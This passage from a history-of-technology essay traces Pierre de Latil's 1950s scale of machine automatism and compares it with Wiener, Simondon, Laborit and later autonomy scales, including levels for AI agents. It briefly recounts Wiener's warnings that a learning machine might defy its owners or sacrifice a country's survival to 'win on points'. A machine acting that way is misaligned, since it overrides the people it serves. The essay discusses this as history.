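The feedback heater from the earlier example can go wrong in the same way, though the example is not Wiener's. Suppose it is again 0 °C outdoors and the target is 20 °C, but a lamp beside the thermometer makes it read 5 °C too high. The heater cuts its power to about 7.6 kW, and the room cools to about 15.3 °C while the thermometer reads 20.3 °C. A heater that always runs at 10 kW ranks lower on de Latil's scale, but it would have kept the room at 20 °C. Stronger feedback makes the room slightly colder. With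 a multiplier of 99 instead of 9, the room settles at almost exactly 15 °C, because the heater brings the thermometer's incorrect reading closer to 20 °C.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) distinguished "know-how", the ability to achieve a purpose, from "know-what", the ability to decide what the purpose should be. He told of an American engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism interested him, though he cared little for the music. In a later revised edition, he warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, while one that can learn need not decide as its owners would. In a 1949 essay quoted by Vice, he wrote that each degree of independence people give to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance" of their wishes. De Latil's scale also has degrees of independence, but he treated them as degrees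 of delegation.

Wiener did agree with de Latil that the danger to society comes from what people make of the machine rather than from the machine itself. But he took this as a reason for people to keep full responsibility for their choices, and he thought they could easily lose control by handing those choices over.

### "Works of death"

De Latil opened the book by comparing cybernetics with atomic science. Both came out of the war, he wrote, but the atomic revolution affected only technology, while cybernetics promised the greatest revolution in philosophy as well as science (pp. 13–14). In Johnson's reading, this presents cybernetics as the peaceful counterpart of the bomb. Much later in the book, de Latil admitted that the miraculous machines that could draw on all the resources of cybernetics seemed usable only for "works of death" (p. 261).

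Johnson treats the remark as a brief exception. He finds that the French books mostly present guided missiles and pilotless rockets as facts, at the forefront of automatic machinery, with little of Wiener's moral unease. Wiener had done wartime work, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he refused to take part in research with military potential. In 1960 he considered a machine that would learn from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

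De Latil and Wiener also differed in tone about automation at work. De Latil devoted a chapter to factories without workers, and Johnson counts him among the writers who expected machines to free people from servitude. Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and feared it would cause worse unemployment than in the 1930s, although meetings with business managers later made him somewhat less pessimistic.

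De Latil was optimistic about machines and did not warn that they would take control. His one dark remark was about the uses people were finding for them.

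## Who used the scale after 1953

De Latil's book had many readers, but there is little sign that they used his scale. Most later mentions are simple citations, and a writer can cite the book for its robots while ignoring the degrees of automatism. The rankings of machines most like his come from people who may never have read the book.

### Translations and readers

Y. M. Golla translated de Latil's book into English, and Sidgwick and Jackson published the translation in London in 1956. The Boston edition, *Thinking by Machine* (1957), has a four-page foreword by Isaac Asimov. Carpenter reports that Wiener approved of the book but does not say what Wiener thought of the classification.

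In France, Gallimard published the book in a series directed by the biologist Jean Rostand. French defence libraries catalogue both the 1953 volume and a later printing, de Latil's *La pensée artificielle* (1955), as the eleventh edition, so the edition number is a poor guide to sales. De Latil's intended readership is also unclear. Carpenter describes the book as aimed at younger readers, whereas Johnson treats it as an introduction for the educated public and finds its chapter on computers fairly technical. A child would find it hard to follow a table that ranks machines by the freedom of their "who", "what" and "how".

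English readers probably met the scale in plainer language. Johnson compared the English translations of de Latil and Guilbaud with the originals and found that the translations used fewer terms for control. Readers of de Latil's book in English would therefore have had less help distinguishing an order from the correction of its result, which is the difference between the lower and upper degrees of his scale.

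Spanish speakers knew the book as *El pensamiento artificial*. An early Argentine article on cybernetics lists it with Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* and Ashby's *Design for a Brain* among titles that reflected how recent technology had dazzled engineers and scientists. The Spanish title is misleading, because de Latil rejected the idea of a thinking machine.

### Guilbaud and Ducrocq

The two French introductions that followed de Latil's also describe machines as a progression. Guilbaud's *La cybernétique* (1954) does not number the stages. Machines were not its main subject, and more than half of its 128 pages cover codes, messages and the mathematics of information.

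Ducrocq's *Découverte de la cybernétique* (1955) comes closer to a full scale. He started with the human body. In everyday life, he wrote, a person acts as captain, pilot and helmsman by turns or all at once, and this confusion makes human action remarkably flexible. People then picked up sharp flints, learned to copy and improve them, and developed more kinds of tool. Until the end of the eighteenth century, machines ran on human effort or natural forces. Steam engines and electric motors removed that limit.

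Ducrocq thought it demeaning to use factory workers as links in a feedback loop, and predicted that people, who had already stopped powering machines, would soon stop steering them. He saw the same change in aviation. In 1930 a pilot handled an aeroplane much as a rider handles a horse, but by the 1950s radar and electronic instruments came between the pilot and the aircraft. An automatic pilot had to correct deviations in three dimensions at once, and a deviation in one causes a deviation in another.

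In Ducrocq's history, people hand over first the effort and then the direction of work to machines. De Latil's definition of the machine as a recorder of thought covers only the direction. For Ducrocq, an electric drill is a machine and a hand drill is a tool, because a motor supplies the electric drill's energy. Unless de Latil meant his first degree for powered tools of this kind, the motor should make no difference on his criterion, since the user still decides where to drill and when to stop.

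Neither man necessarily borrowed from de Latil. All three belonged to the Cercle d'études cybernétiques and could draw on the short history of technology in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which runs from clockwork through steam to electronics. Johnson finds the general outline of that history in the work of all three. He also cites the historian Ronan Le Roux, who says that Wiener's *Cybernetics* was not a general theory of machines but that French readers took it in that direction. Members of this group ranked machines, and de Latil did so most systematically.

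### Simondon against ranking by automatism

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* (1958) that ranking machines by automatism was a mistake. He considered automatism a rather low level of technical perfection, although people who idolise machines, he wrote, assume that a more automatic machine is a more perfect one. To make a machine automatic, its designers have to sacrifice many of its possible functions and uses. A lathe geared to repeat one table leg, for instance, can make nothing else, while a hand-guided lathe can also make a candlestick. He thought people automated machines more often for economic or social reasons than for technical ones.

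He valued a "margin of indetermination", meaning that part of how a machine works is not fixed in advance, so outside information can affect it. He called such machines open. He thought they would still need people to coordinate them, as an orchestra needs a conductor.

Simondon's objection mostly does not apply to de Latil, because the two men used "automatism" differently. The closed, predetermined machine that Simondon called automatic is de Latil's second degree, the rigid programme. Both ranked machines that respond to their surroundings above those that do not.

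De Latil and Simondon disagree about the computer, which de Latil ranked low. Simondon denied that modern calculating machines are pure automata, because their circuits can be switched in a vast number of ways, so the same machine can extract cube roots or translate a simple text. His view, which has lasted better, considers the range of programs that people could give a computer, while de Latil's considers a computer in the middle of one program, when everything has been settled.

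His second objection was to classification itself. He complained that cybernetics had started by sorting technical objects into genera and species using external criteria. He argued that technical objects have various degrees of automatism in their organisation, and that there is no species of automata. He wanted to understand a machine through its development, in which parts that each did one job come to do several. His example was the air-cooled engine, where the fins on the cylinder head both cool and stiffen it.

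De Latil's scale does not measure that improvement. The fins take no decision away from the driver, so an engine with them has the same degree of automatism as one without. De Latil could answer that he was measuring how much people delegate to a machine, not how well it is designed. But he also presented the degrees as a history of progress, and much of the progress in machines has been of the kind Simondon described.

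Simondon attributes the belief in automatism to idolaters of the machine in general, without naming de Latil, and directs his criticism of classification at Wiener and cybernetics. Both Simondon and de Latil use the phrase "degrees of automatism", but it is ordinary French, so it isn't evidence that Simondon took it from de Latil. Simondon's work also has much in common with Lafitte's, though apparently Lafitte did not influence him directly.

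### Laborit's signed copy

Henri Laborit (1914–1995) is the later thinker with the best-documented connection to the book. He was a French surgeon and neurobiologist who developed a method of anaesthesia by artificial hibernation for operating on the war-wounded, and later applied cybernetics to cities. The 1955 printing in the defence library carries a handwritten dedication to him from de Latil. This shows that the two men were in contact, but not that Laborit read the book or used the table. He did not need the book to learn about cybernetics. Harpet (2015), in *L’homme et la ville, approche systémique de l’urbanisme*, dates Laborit's reading of the cyberneticians from 1950, three years before the book came out.

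Laborit's vocabulary is the other possible link. His book *L'homme et la ville* (1971), which grew out of a course for planning students at Vincennes, begins with a primer on cybernetics and discusses the city in terms of effectors. According to Harpet, the city is an effector because it acts to maintain the structure of the human group, and the group is the "factor" that produces it. Harpet and Pincetl (2019), in *Des modèles pour comprendre la complexité des systèmes urbains*, instead call the human group the effector and the city its effect. In both accounts, the terms describe what acts on what and do not rank anything.

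Laborit (1978), in *Biologie des comportements et écologie*, credits Couffignal with the remark that an effector needs a goal in order to act. De Latil also cited Couffignal, so the language Laborit and de Latil share may have come from Couffignal.

The 1978 article comes closer to de Latil when it describes industrial machines in terms very like his recorder of thought. Laborit wrote that these machines store technical information once and for all and can make many goods quickly, while the information in a worker's nervous system is less efficient because it is less automated. But de Latil wrote as if humanity as a whole were delegating to its machines, whereas Laborit argued that the people who gained were the technocrats and bureaucrats who could handle abstract information, and who rose in the hierarchy as machines spread.

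Laborit also had his own scale, for the nervous system. At the first level, a stimulus sets off an automatic action that cannot adapt. At the second, the memory of earlier pleasant or unpleasant results affects the action. At the third, which depends on the cortex, the individual imagines a result in advance and works out a strategy for reaching it. The first level seems similar to de Latil's rigid programme, but it would also include a simple thermostat, which responds to the room's temperature by a fixed rule and remembers nothing. The thermostat is at de Latil's fourth degree because it has feedback.

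The two men also treated outside control differently. De Latil gave a machine a higher degree the less it depended on people for commands. Laborit described a living thing as a hierarchy of levels, from the chemical reaction through the cell and the organ to the whole body. Each level keeps itself steady by feedback but receives its commands from the level above, an arrangement he called a servomechanism. A thermostat set by a person is similar.

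The 1978 article does not mention de Latil, but its bibliography lists only three books, all by Laborit, so we can infer almost nothing from the omission. Harpet and Pincetl, who write about Laborit, list *La pensée artificielle* among their references, but that does not show that Laborit himself drew on it. *Henri Laborit et la cybernétique* (2018), an appendix to Le Roux's history of French cybernetics, includes a previously unpublished text by Laborit. For now, the signed copy is evidence only that Laborit and de Latil were acquainted.

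### What historians take from the book

Historians have mostly used *La pensée artificielle* as a record of its time rather than for its degrees of automatism. Margaret Boden, in her article on Grey Walter's tortoises, used it as a source for an early reaction to the robots. Carpenter took photographs from it, including one of Couffignal with the American computer pioneer Howard Aiken. He also counts the book among the few useful results of the 1951 Paris conference.

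Johnson discusses the degrees as evidence of how the French received cybernetics, but does not use them to classify machines. He names Simondon, Michel Serres, Edgar Morin, Jacques Derrida and others as later thinkers for whom cybernetics mattered, without suggesting that any of them took up de Latil's ranking.

*L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?*, by Le Roux, covers French attempts at a general theory of machines, but de Latil's scale is not among the three projects it presents, which are those of Lafitte, Couffignal and Riguet. Couffignal's "mechanical analysis" of 1938 anticipated the later practice of describing a machine by its functions, and Riguet's theory, from the early 1950s, was algebraic. De Latil was a journalist explaining the field to the public, while these three were specialists proposing theories to other specialists, and this difference could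 alone explain his absence.

Johnson's article suggests a further reason for the neglect. Historians of ideas have paid most attention to the side of cybernetics that deals with codes and messages, because it contributed to structuralism. Guilbaud, for example, introduced the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to cybernetics and worked with the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Historians have paid less attention to the side that deals with machines and control, and to popular science writing, and de Latil's scale belongs to both.

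### Later scales of automation and autonomy

Several later scales resemble de Latil's. James Bright's *Automation and Management* (1958) ranks factory equipment on seventeen levels, from the bare hand through powered tools and fixed programmes to machines that correct their own performance. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) ranks ways of dividing decisions between a person and a computer on ten levels, from the person making all the decisions to the computer deciding whether to act and whether to tell the person afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks software agents on five levels by the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. It is an open question whether any of the three cites de Latil. If one does not, its authors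 may still have met his idea at second hand, or they may have worked it out from the machines they studied.

Bright's scale is the nearest to de Latil's in subject and date. Both start with unaided work or hand tools, move on to fixed programmes and put self-correction near the top. However, Bright reserved his highest level for machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust beforehand, much as the 1943 paper ranked prediction above plain feedback.

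The two more recent scales measure whether a person can step in, which de Latil's degrees leave out. For example, two heaters might have the same room thermometer and the same rule for setting the power, but one might change its power immediately while the other displays the proposed change and waits for somebody to press a button. Sheridan and Verplank would put these heaters at different levels, and Feng and colleagues would call the person with the button an approver. Both heaters use feedback to correct the room temperature, and the known descriptions of de Latil's degrees don't distinguish between them.
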